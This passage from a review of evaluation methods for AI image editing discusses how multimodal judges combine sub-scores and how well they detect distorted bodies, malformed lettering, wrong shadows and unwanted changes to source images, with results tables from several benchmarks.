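Yang and colleagues also asked people which edit in each pair they preferred overall. The plain mean of the judge's three scores correlated with these preferences at 0.386, compared with 0.334 for the geometric mean. This suggests that people let a strength at least partly make up for a weakness.

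*Complex-Edit*'s result is weaker evidence against *VIEScore*'s rule than it may seem, because Yang and colleagues didn't compare the mean with a minimum. The images also came from two fairly capable editors, neither of which averaged below 6.5 on any of the three scores for either the easiest or the hardest instructions. The geometric mean is most useful for catching complete failures on one dimension, and the test probably included few of them.

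A plain mean can hide a very low score. On the hardest instructions, AnyEdit's scores of 1.60, 8.15 and 7.25 average 5.67, less than a point behind UltraEdit's 6.59, even though AnyEdit did very little of what the user asked. Their lowest scores, 1.60 and 5.93, are much further apart. Weighting the scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as with the untouched photograph in *UniREditBench*. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026), a study of repeated edits, gives 40 of 100 points to progress on the instructions, which still leaves 60 for consistency between edits, visual quality and preservation.

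Taking the minimum score is defensible when one serious fault makes the image useless. A shop can't use a product photograph with the wrong label, however good the lighting is. Grebe and colleagues' success rule is similar, since an edit has to meet all four criteria. The evidence favours an average for predicting which of two decent edits people will prefer.

Taking the minimum can also limit double counting. Suppose an image has a six-fingered hand but would otherwise get 9 on all four sub-scores. If the judge lowers only the artefact score to 5, the mean is 8. If it also lowers naturalness to 5, the mean falls to 7, even though the fault is the same. The lowest sub-score is 5 in both cases, and *VIEScore*'s rule gives √(9 × 5) ≈ 6.7 in both. *VIEScore* still double counts a fault that lowers both SC and PQ, as a misspelt sign might, because it takes a separate minimum for each.

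However, the lowest sub-score is sensitive to noise. Suppose an edit deserves 7 on all four sub-scores, but the judge gives each a 6 or an 8 at random. The mean will still be 7 on average, but the lowest sub-score will average about 6.1. Adding sub-scores would lower it further, so a more detailed rubric could give the same image a lower score.

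## Whether judges notice distorted bodies, garbled text and implausible scenes

If a judge misses a defect, no formula for combining scores can correct for it. Researchers test judges by showing them images with known defects and checking whether they report the defects or give the images lower scores. A useful test also needs images without defects, because otherwise a judge could pass by finding fault with every image.

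### What one severe defect costs

Once a judge notices a defect, the rubric determines how much it affects the score. The simplest scheme is an overall quality level, like the human PQ score in *ImagenHub*, which gives 0.5 to any image with recognisable objects and some artefacts.

Other rubrics list types of defect. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a model for generating and editing images, has separate items for sharpness, general artefacts, eyes, hands and limbs. An image that doesn't show a body part automatically passes the item for that part. In *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), the judge checks the face, hands and limbs but gives a single yes/no verdict on whether the image contains a severe distortion.

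A third scheme deducts points for each fault. *Training-Free Multi-Concept Image Editing* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2026) adapted a 2024 rubric that scores image quality out of 10. The judge takes off 3 points for each deformity, 2 for a noticeable problem with texture, lighting or colour, and 1 for a minor flaw.

Suppose one portrait is perfect except for a hand with fused fingers, and another has three small blurry patches.

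| Scheme | Fused fingers | Three blurry patches |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (0, 0.5 or 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of five pass/fail items | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One verdict on severe distortion | Fail | Pass |
| Deductions from 10 | 7 | 7 |

Most people would probably mind the hand more, but only the yes/no verdict scores the two portraits differently. However, that verdict gives the same failing result to a portrait with one bad hand and to one with two bad hands and a melted face. Deductions distinguish those two, but they subtract as much for a sixth finger as for a melted face.

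A landscape automatically passes the items for eyes, hands and limbs. If the score is an average of all the items, an image model could raise it by keeping people's hands out of view.

Under the deduction rubric, GPT-4V's average image-quality scores for four editing methods ranged from about 7.5 to 8.9, so the average image lost fewer points than the rubric deducts for one deformity. Foteinopoulou and colleagues had people rank the methods but not count deformities, so GPT-4V may have missed some. They also told GPT-4V to try to avoid ties, which could lead it to report a flaw in one of two clean images.

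### Obvious defects and clean controls

*SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 general models on 950 images with 3,681 multiple-choice questions. Half of the images (475) have one obvious defect. Most of these came directly from image generators such as Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein. For the other 119, the researchers had a model redraw one body part, such as a hand, in a generated image until the part came out wrong.

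The other half are controls, consisting of 356 real photographs with similar content and the 119 generated images before they were redrawn.

For each defective image and each photograph, the judge answers four separate questions: whether there is an obvious defect, which part of the scene it affects, which of four boxes contains it, and which description fits it. The last three include the option "none of these", which is correct for every control. The judge answers only those three for the clean generated images, because they might have small flaws unrelated to the redrawn part.

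The table shows results, in percent, for people and seven of the models. The first two columns of figures come from the question about whether there is a defect.

| Judge | Defects missed | False alarms on photographs | All four answers right, defective images | All three answers right, clean generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 49.7 | 53.3 | 0 |
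| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.6 | 6.7 | 32.6 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.7 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.4 | 0 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66.7 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.4 | 0 | 1.9 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 84.9 |

Only four of the 20 models detected more than half of the defects. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported almost all of them, but it also reported defects in half of the real photographs. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 95 percent of the defects. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite best balanced detecting defects with avoiding false alarms.

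Some of these misses seem to come from caution about reporting defects. Qwen3.5-35B reported a defect in only 20.6 percent of the defective images, but it picked the correct description in 51.6 percent when given a list of options. Judges had instructions not to report minor or debatable flaws, so different wording might have changed the balance between misses and false alarms.

The photographs may be too easy as controls. The instructions told judges to treat any real photograph as free of defects, so a judge could answer correctly by recognising a photograph without checking it for defects. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all the questions correctly for 96 percent of the photographs but for under 1 percent of the clean generated images. It chose at least one defect that wasn't there in nearly all of the clean generated images.

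The clean generated controls are more relevant to scoring generated images. But each question about them mentions four possible defects, and one wrong answer out of three is enough to fail. Judges would probably raise fewer false alarms if the questions didn't mention specific defects.

Zhang and colleagues also report how often a judge answered all four questions correctly for each type of defect, which is a stricter test than noticing that something is wrong.

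| Judge | Body plan, such as a third arm | Merged or detached parts | One malformed part | Physics, text or identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0 | 62.4 | 42.4 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 20.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35.0 | 34.4 | 25.4 | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.6 | 13.6 | 5.1 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.7 |

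No type of defect was hardest for every judge. Single malformed parts, such as a smeared hand, were the type Claude judged best and four of the other five judged worst. A second judge could therefore catch some defects that the first one misses. For 148 of the 475 defective images, though, none of the 20 models got all four answers right.

### Planted errors and unchanged scores

A judge can detect a defect and still give the image a high score, so Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) examined the scores themselves in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They generated images for 750 prompts with Gemini 3 Pro Image and used the same model to add errors, such as a shadow that points towards the light or a coffee shop sign that reads "COEFEE". After human checks, they had 1,844 images with an error that should lower the score and 519 with a harmless change.

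In the table, a miss is an error that left the score unchanged, and a false alarm is a harmless change that affected it. When the judge compared two images, it received each pair in both orders, and a miss means it failed to choose the original consistently. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | One image, no criteria: misses | False alarms | One image, separate dimensions: misses | False alarms | Two images, separate dimensions: misses | False alarms |
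|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 17.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 34.0 | 57.0 | 24.4 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 23.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8 | 31.7 | 46.5 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 81.0 |

Khan and colleagues recommend comparing two images on separate dimensions, since this gave the fewest misses. That advice is less convincing because, with separate dimensions, GPT-5.4's scores changed for 57 percent of the harmless edits as well as 66 percent of the real errors. An error counts as missed only if every relevant score stays the same, so adding dimensions can reduce misses just by giving scores more chances to vary at random.

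In the comparisons, too, the low miss rates don't show that the judges found the planted errors. A judge that always chose the original image would have no misses, and these judges seldom treated a harmlessly edited image as equal to the original. Some of those choices may have been reasonable, because editing can slightly degrade an image even when the requested change is harmless.

Khan and colleagues found that adding a general scoring guide without separate dimensions made little difference. Gemini's miss rate stayed at 46.2 percent, and Claude's rose from 53.1 to 56.3 percent. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and in tests of single images, a medium amount worked better than a high one. Judges also sometimes described an error in their written reasons without lowering the score.

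On average across the judges, errors in physics and in cause and effect were the hardest to detect, whether the judge saw one image or two, while errors such as mixed styles and unfinished scenes were the easiest. Khan and colleagues didn't plant any anatomical errors, so *SALART-VQA* is more informative about those.

### Detectors for distorted bodies

A specialised detector is an alternative to a general judge. RichHF-18K, a dataset from 2023, contains about 18,000 generated images on which people marked the implausible regions. A model trained on the dataset predicts those regions as a heat map, which shows a developer where the problem is as well as how bad the image looks.

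Later detectors focused on human anatomy. HADM and AHD draw boxes around distorted body parts, DiffDoctor marks individual pixels, and MagicAssessor is a multimodal model further trained on labelled defects. Such detectors typically need 30,000 to 300,000 labelled images, and developers may have to collect more when new image models make different mistakes.

Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, argue that a general model can do this job with a few hundred labels and no change to its weights. Their system works as follows:

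1. It gives the image to several specialists, each of which looks for one defect, such as a deformed hand or a missing foot. Each specialist is a general model with its own instructions.
2. An object detector cuts out the relevant regions, such as each person, so that small defects appear larger. The specialist sees both the cut-out and the whole image.
3. The specialist also sees ten labelled examples that resemble the image, half with the defect and half without.
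4. Before the system goes into use, a language model writes many versions of the instructions, ranging from "report a defect only if you are sure" to "report it even if you are unsure". The system keeps the version that works best on a set of labelled images.
5. If any specialist reports a defect in any region, the system labels the whole image as defective.

Burgess and colleagues tested ArtifactLens on five datasets of generated people. In the table, precision is the share of images reported as defective that really are, and recall is the share of defective images that the system reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). The last column gives false alarms, estimated from precision and recall by assuming two thirds of the test images are defective, which is close to the share in the datasets.

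| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated false alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 0.817 | 0.435 | 0.560 | 20% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.807 | 0.135 | 0.217 | 6% |
| MagicAssessor | 0.808 | 0.720 | 0.754 | 34% |
| HADM | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.758 | 45% |
| ArtifactLens with GPT-4o | 0.766 | 0.865 | 0.802 | 53% |
| ArtifactLens with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.906 | 0.817 | 59% |
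| Reporting every image | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 100% |

ArtifactLens has the highest F1 and finds more than twice as many defective images as Gemini does with a plain prompt. But labeling every image defective would give an F1 of about 0.80, since most of the images are defective. F1 therefore favors models that report defects often, and much of the gain may come from getting a model that reports too few defects to report more. That could still be useful for filtering training data, where a developer can tolerate discarding good images, but it would be a serious problem in a leaderboard score.

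ArtifactLens's best result used up to 5,000 labelled images. With 400, including 200 set aside for choosing instructions, its F1 was 0.744, slightly below the 0.758 of HADM, the best trained detector. The claim about a few hundred labels therefore holds in the sense that ArtifactLens roughly matches trained detectors with a fraction of the labels they use.

Most of the improvement came from the labelled examples. In one test, removing them lowered F1 by 0.27 on average across five general models, while removing the rewritten instructions lowered it by only 0.02. Replacing the specialists with a single model lowered F1 by 0.05, so a developer could avoid most of the computation by accepting a slightly worse detector.

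People don't agree perfectly about these defects either. When ten people looked for distorted hands in 600 of the images, the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.64. Their majority verdict had a recall of only 0.618 against the datasets' labels. People got almost everything right in *SALART-VQA* because Zhang and colleagues had kept only obvious defects on which three reviewers agreed. People are much more likely to disagree about small, blurred or partly hidden hands.

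### Reading the letters

Text seems easier to check because the prompt often gives the exact words. Optical character recognition (OCR) software reads the text in the image, and a program compares it with the requested text. A common score is

character similarity = 1 − edits/length of the requested text

where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character. If a sign should read "OPEN DAILY" and the image shows "OPEM DALY", one letter is wrong and one is missing. That makes two edits for ten characters, including the space, so the similarity is 0.8. Word accuracy is zero, because neither word is correct.

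Character similarity is better for measuring progress, and word accuracy is better for deciding whether a shop could use a generated sign. Neither works well if the text-recognition software reads the words in a different order from the one requested, so some scores match each requested word to the most similar word in the image and penalise any words left over.

All of these scores assume that the software transcribes the text as it appears in the image. If the N in "OPEN" has an extra stroke, the software may still return "OPEN", and the image gets a perfect score. In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this error in both OCR software and general models, which use learned language patterns to correct malformed letters. They found that both also skip badly blurred text. This lowers the score if the prompt asked for the text, but blurred gibberish that the prompt didn't ask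 for may not affect it.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well different readers reported malformed characters. A reader's count had to be between 0.7 and about 1.4 times the true number.

| Reader | Recall, English | F1, English | F1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 (OCR software) | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.076 | 0.107 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
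| TextPecker, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.969 | 0.862 | 0.925 |

The result for PP-OCRv5 is unsurprising, since OCR software is designed to recover the intended text. The general models' results are more worrying because they had instructions to look for malformed characters. TextPecker was trained on 1.4 million samples, some with human labels and others with strokes a program had deleted, swapped or added. The test images came from the same collection, so TextPecker's lead might be smaller on text from a new image model.

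*OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) describes the same habit in a different setting. Multimodal models that had to transcribe students' handwritten work sometimes corrected the students' mistakes.

*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that two OCR systems gave consistent error rates on generated text, and that GPT-4.1 rated most of the characters as clear. But two systems can agree because they make the same corrections, and Zhu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt a general model's ratings of whether letters are well formed. The two papers are compatible if most letters are well formed and readers tend to miss the few that aren't.

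A separate score for the shape of letters would address this. Zhu and colleagues calculate one as 1 minus the share of malformed characters, so text with one malformed character in ten scores 0.9. For training, they multiply that share by five because a single malformed letter can spoil a sign, so the same text scores 0.5.

### Light, shadow and physics

An image with perfect hands and readable text can still show an impossible scene. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice, using 458 photographs of objects with shadows. The researchers mirrored each object together with its shadow and left the background unchanged, so the shadow no longer matched the light in the scene. Three students provided the human results, on 80 scenes per task.

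| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a visible shadow points left or right | 50% | 88.1% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| Work out where a missing shadow should fall (three options) | 33.3% | 46.4% | 50.8% | 85.7% |
| Tell whether the shadow in one image is consistent with the scene | 50% | 52.7% | 52.4% | 92.6% |
| Choose the image with the correct shadow from two | 50% | 54.1% | 63.0% | 90.9% |

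Both models could usually identify which way a shadow pointed, but were poor at judging whether it should point that way. None of the 19 open models scored above 56 percent when choosing between two images, and step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that specific questions improved a judge's scores for lighting only slightly, and Parthasarathy and colleagues found near-random results for impossible joints.

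Morita and colleagues improved the judge's answers by having an image generator draw the missing shadow. The judge then read the shadow's direction from the picture, which also helped it catch wrong shadows that it had previously accepted. Image generators learn by reproducing realistic pictures, so they may be a better source of information about light than models that learn mainly to write about pictures.

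Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, tested image editing without judges. They took about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs with a lamp on and off, gave an image editor one photograph from each pair, and asked it to switch the lamp on or off. To measure the lamp's effect, they divided each pixel's brightness in the "on" image by its brightness in the "off" image. They then compared these ratios for the real pair and the edited one.

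An editor might reasonably choose a brighter bulb or a different exposure, which stretches and shifts all these ratios. Küchler and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting the median ratio and dividing by the typical distance from it, which leaves the pattern of light across the room. Older measures such as LPIPS were unsuitable, partly because an editor that left the image unchanged sometimes scored best.

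The best editors came very close to the real photographs. Google's Nano Banana Pro ranked first and the open model Qwen-Image-Edit ranked third. All six editors made more mistakes in areas that received little light from the lamp. Küchler and colleagues also tried general models as judges and found them unsuitable for such detailed analysis. But their own method needs a photograph of the correct result, so it can't score a picture of an imaginary room.

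Besides shadows and lighting, *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) separates reflections, support and contact between objects, how surfaces respond to light, and which objects are in front of others. A rubric could score these aspects of realism individually, so a developer would know whether a low score came from a floating chair or a wrong reflection. The shadow results suggest that judges would need testing on each aspect before anyone relied on the scores.

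### How often the defects occur

None of these studies measured how often the newest image models produce defects, and their datasets can't provide a reliable estimate. About two thirds of the images in the anatomy datasets are defective, but those images come from older models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1. Zhang and colleagues kept about 330 defective images from a pool of around 13,000, or 2.5 percent. They chose scenes that often cause problems, which raises the figure, but discarded subtle or hard-to-describe defects, which lowers it.

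They also show an image from ChatGPT Image 2, released in 2026, that looks plausible overall but has several clear faults. So recent models still produce defects, though one example can't show how often.

Better figures are available for lettering, although they come from TextPecker itself and cover models released by 2025. About 3.6 percent of the English characters drawn by Qwen-Image were malformed, compared with about 33 percent for FLUX.1 dev. If Qwen-Image's errors were spread evenly, 28 percent of nine-letter signs would have at least one malformed letter. The errors are more common in small, dense text, so a large, simple sign should have fewer.

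The frequency of defects affects which judge is most useful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images have an obvious defect, and judges raise false alarms as often as they did on the photographs in *SALART-VQA*. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 99 defective images and 447 clean ones, so only 18 percent of its flags would be correct. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would flag 83 defective images and 61 clean ones, so 58 percent would be correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 images had a defect, and Flash Lite's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 11 percent of its flags would be correct.

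## Whether judges notice unwanted changes to the source image

To score source consistency, a judge has to work out which changes the instruction allows, then compare the edited image with the original to find any others. If an editor is told to paint a car blue and also adds a window to the house, the result can look perfect to anyone who hasn't seen the original. By contrast, a judge can find a flaw such as a sixth finger by looking at the edited image alone.

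Instructions rarely list them all. "Make the car blue" covers the car's reflection too, and "remove the car" means removing its shadow and inventing the stretch of road behind it. "Make it night" changes nearly every pixel, but the house should keep its windows. Everything else should match the source, including the colours and the framing. (Borders and overlays are unrequested changes too, but *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) adds them to finished edits to test judges for bias.)

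### Full marks for doing nothing

Changing too little helps an editor's consistency score, since an untouched photograph is perfectly consistent with the source. On the leaderboard in *GEditBench v2*, GLM-Image had the highest consistency score of 16 editors (1109 Elo points) and the lowest score for following instructions (787). GPT Image 1.5 had the highest score for following instructions (1260) and the second lowest for consistency (846).

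Nano Banana Pro nearly matched GLM-Image on consistency (1108) and scored 1126 for following instructions, so an editing model can both preserve the source image and follow instructions. The consistency scores alone would make the two models look about equally good, so a consistency score means little without an alignment score.

### Comparing two similar images

In 2024, Ku and colleagues found that judges, including GPT-4o, sometimes took the source and the edited image for the same picture when the edit covered only a small patch or changed a colour or texture, even though people could see that it had worked. A judge that makes this mistake can score alignment too low if the change was requested, or source consistency too high if it was accidental.

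Current judges vary widely in how well they notice unwanted changes. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 questions about pairs of similar images. Each question offers one true difference, two false ones and the option that the images are identical. Some differences are changes in content, such as a missing bird or a different letter on a sign. Others are low-level changes to texture, noise, brightness or overall colour.

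Three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) answered 53 to 71 percent of the content questions correctly but only 9 to 33 percent of the low-level ones. Guessing would give 25 percent. Most of their mistakes were saying that the images were identical, which they did on 51 to 81 percent of the low-level questions. Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model, got 89 percent of the low-level questions right. Grok 4.3, a large commercial model, got 41 percent, with only 5 percent on noise and 15 percent on texture. So a developer can't assume that a large, recent model will notice low-level changes.

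Even 89 percent probably overstates how well a judge would do with real edits. The questions tell the judge what the difference might be, whereas a judge scoring an edit has to find it unaided. All the pairs contain a real change, so the test can't measure how often a judge reports changes that aren't there. Wan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges often report such changes.

*VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) also reports a gap between models and people in comparing subtly different images. Training can help. In *Same or Not?*, Marsili and Mehta (2025) built a training set of 561,000 questions about whether two similar images show the same object. Models trained on it got better at fine-grained recognition, even for kinds of images it didn't include. This should help a judge notice when an editor has replaced someone's dog with a similar one.

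### Measuring everything outside the edit

Software that compares pixels can detect small changes, so some researchers measure consistency directly. But whole-image measures can favor editing models that change too little or too much, as they did with Text2Live and SDEdit. In *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with sets of three images: a copy of the source with added noise, a good edit, and a new image generated from the instruction. The table shows how often each measure gave each image the best score. L2 is the distance between two images' pixel values.

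| Measure | Noisy copy | Good edit | New image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO similarity | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| L2 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| CLIPScore | 4% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| BPM | 12% | 87% | 1% |

BPM (Balancing Preservation and Modification) is their own metric, which treats the edited region and the rest of the image separately:

1. A language model reads the instruction and names the object to change and the object that should result. It also states whether the size or position should change.
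2. Detection and segmentation software outlines the object in both images.
3. A program compares the pixels outside both outlines. The preservation score is 1 minus their L2 distance.
4. Inside the edited region, CLIP checks whether the object changed in the requested direction, for example from a clock to a street sign.
5. Two pass/fail checks cover the object's size and position.

The program excludes both outlines because an object may move, in which case its old and new locations should both change. In a manual check of 100 edits, the software located the edited region correctly in 97.

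On pairs of local edits, BPM ranked the two images as people did 79.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for GPT-4o and 70.2 percent for L2 on the whole image. Most of this lead seems to come from checking the edit itself rather than from excluding the edited region when scoring preservation. When people rated preservation alone, BPM's preservation score matched their rankings in 82.9, 89.3 and 75.7 percent of cases across three pairs of editors, and L2 on the whole image matched them about as often, in 81.6, 89.3 and 74.3 percent. The editors were also old ones, such as InstructPix2Pix and DALL-E 2, and may have damaged the background enough for any measure to detect.

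Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EdiVal-Agent*, compare objects one by one. A multimodal model lists the objects in the photograph, such as "metal yellow sign", and a detector locates each one. The program keeps track of which objects no instruction has touched. After each edit, it compares every untouched object with the original using DINO features, and does the same for the background, meaning everything outside the objects' boxes. The score is

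consistency = ½ × (background similarity + average similarity of untouched objects)

Suppose an edit leaves the background at 0.98 and two objects at 0.97, but rewrites a shop sign, whose similarity falls to 0.60. The three objects average 0.85, and the score is about 0.91. With nine intact objects instead of two, the score would be about 0.96, so an unwanted change lowers the score less when the photograph contains more objects. Reporting the lowest object score as well would reveal the change in both cases.

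Chen and colleagues report 81.3 percent agreement between their instruction-following score and people, but this figure doesn't measure how well the consistency score matches human judgement.

Their method does have an advantage for repeated edits, because it always compares the result with the original photograph. *FreqEdit* reports that the output of strong editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext stays good for about five edits in a row and then deteriorates badly. Faces and bodies drift from the original person, edges become too sharp, and details such as skin pores disappear. A judge that compared each image only with the previous one might accept every step even if the last image shows a different person.

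### Turning on a lamp

Measuring changes outside the edited area assumes that a correct edit leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Suppose the source is a dark living room and the instruction is "turn on the lamp". BPM would probably outline the lamp and check that the rest of the room stayed the same, but a real lamp would also light the walls, the sofa and the floor.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the lamp's light adds 0.2 to every pixel, the average pixel distance is 0.2 and the preservation score falls to about 0.8. An edit that painted the lampshade yellow and left the room dark would score close to 1, so the less realistic edit would get the higher score.

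Li and colleagues tested global edits, and BPM matched human judgments 82.9 percent of the time. But CLIPScore, which doesn't use the source image, matched them 81.7 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that BPM can measure preservation in such edits.

DINO features should be less sensitive to brightness than pixels, which would help in the lamp example, but they would then also be less sensitive to an unwanted colour cast. When an instruction replaces the background, Chen and colleagues stop scoring the background from that edit onwards and compare only the remaining objects. Doing the same in the lamp example would avoid penalising the light on the walls, but a window that had moved would also go unpenalised.

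A better approach may be to choose a measure that the requested change shouldn't affect. For colour edits, *GEditBench v2* compares only the lightness of the edited object, which allows a car to turn blue but not to change shape. For changes of material, it compares depth maps, which estimate how far away each point is. A depth map could also help with the lamp, since the furniture should stay where it was. However, it couldn't distinguish a wall lit by a warm bulb from a wall the editor had painted yellow. Küchler and colleagues could check the light itself, but only because they had a real photograph of each room with the lamp on.

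### Training a judge on the measurements

*GEditBench v2* also uses region measurements to train PVC-Judge, which chooses the more consistent of two edits. Seven editors produced about 180,000 images for its training data. For edits to objects, software separated the edited region from the rest of the image and measured each with suitable metrics, such as LPIPS outside the edit. For edits to people, it also compared the face, hair and body, except whichever one the instruction changed.

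Images scoring in the top 30 percent became possible winners, and those in the bottom 30 percent became possible losers. A winner had to be better than the loser in one region without being worse in the other, and most of the remaining metrics had to agree. Region metrics don't work for global edits, so Gemini 3 Pro chose the winners for those. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 128,000 pairs in total.

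The test set, VCReward-Bench, has 3,506 pairs covering 21 types of edit. Human experts chose the winner of each pair, and the table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the same winner.

| Judge | Average of 21 tasks | Colour | Removal | Portrait retouching | Overall tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.1 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| PVC-Judge | 81.8 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
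| GPT-5.1 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 73.1 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| EditReward | 67.4 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 59.0 | 49.5 |

PVC-Judge beat GPT-5.1 but not Gemini 3 Pro. EditReward did worse, which is unsurprising because its training ratings combined source consistency with instruction following.

Training raised accuracy by about 11 points on average, whether the labels came from measurements or from Gemini. The measured labels covered adding, removing, replacing, resizing, recolouring and changing the material of objects, while Gemini's covered changes of background, style and tone. This is good evidence that region metrics are useful for training a judge, even if they are crude scores by themselves. But accuracy on portrait retouching didn't improve, although the training data included face-recognition scores.

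VCReward-Bench includes a pair of edits only if the more consistent one is at least as good as the other in instruction following, visual quality and overall quality. This removes cases where an editor wins on consistency by changing too little. It also makes the benchmark easier, because a judge could often choose correctly by picking the edit that looks better overall, without comparing either one with the source.

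### Giving the judge tools

CIGEval, the system presented in *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), keeps a general judge but lets it call four software tools. One locates a named object, one finds where the pixels of two images differ, and one darkens everything except a chosen region. The fourth uses a multimodal model to list the objects in the image with their attributes and relationships.

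In one example, an editor instructed to add water and flowers to a bathtub also added a second tub. With *VIEScore*'s method, GPT-4o noticed some extra flowers and gave the edit 8 out of 10 for avoiding unnecessary changes. In CIGEval, the list of objects included the extra tub, and the judge gave the edit 2.

The table shows the Spearman correlation with human scores for semantic consistency (SC), which cover alignment as well as source consistency.

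| Judge and method | Text-guided editing | Replacing a subject with a given one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, *VIEScore* | 0.406 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4o, CIGEval | 0.409 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *VIEScore* | 0.025 | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CIGEval | 0.257 | 0.486 |

The tools greatly helped the weak judge but barely helped GPT-4o on ordinary edits. They did help GPT-4o when it had to check that a specific object, such as a pair of glasses, had kept its shape and design.

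In a test with 50 images per task, removing the pixel-difference tool lowered CIGEval's average correlation from 0.726 to 0.702, while removing the tool that locates objects lowered it to 0.638. Perhaps the judge needed more help finding the relevant parts of the image than detecting differences. Many editing models also redraw the whole image, so tiny pixel differences can appear even in places that look unchanged.

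Wang and colleagues then trained the small judge on 2,274 examples of GPT-4o using the tools successfully. On text-guided edits held back from training, its correlation rose from 0.459 to 0.592. But before training, its correlation on the full set of images had been only 0.257, so results on the smaller set may be unstable.

### What people see in difficult edits

Human ratings in *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) show how often good editors change things they shouldn't. Five people rated each result from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether it followed the instruction, whether everything else stayed the same, and whether the edit blended in naturally, including its shadows, lighting and perspective. If an edit turns a car blue but leaves its reflection red, raters can give it full marks on the first two questions and a lower score on the third.

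The researchers collected ratings for 1,315 deliberately difficult edits by each of five models. An edit counted as successful on a question if its average rating was at least 4.5. With five raters, at least three must give the top mark to reach that average.

| Editor | Followed the instruction | Kept the rest consistent | Looked natural | Succeeded on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 46.0% | 42.1% | 38.0% | 22.3% |
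| Grok Imagine Pro | 46.9% | 39.2% | 36.6% | 20.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 45.6% | 35.3% | 34.4% | 19.7% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 41.4% | 38.4% | 28.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 42.0% | 9.6% | 21.0% | 5.7% |

GPT Image 1.5 followed instructions about as well as Seedream but kept the rest of the image consistent only a quarter as often. On different images, PVC-Judge also gave GPT Image 1.5 one of the lowest consistency scores, which supports this result.

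When people chose which of two results they preferred, however, GPT Image 1.5 did slightly better than Seedream. Preference votes may therefore reveal little about unwanted changes. Such changes can even raise an editing model's scores. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-Image-1, an earlier OpenAI model, tended to beautify photographs, which earned them higher scores from a model of human preferences, so they leave visual quality out of their overall score.

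Agrawal and colleagues also built an automatic judge from Gemini 3 Flash. It lists the unintended changes before giving a score, and they found that this step-by-step analysis worked better than scoring directly. In *GEditBench v2*, however, writing an analysis first made Qwen3-VL-8B clearly worse at comparing consistency and made little difference to Gemini 3 Pro.

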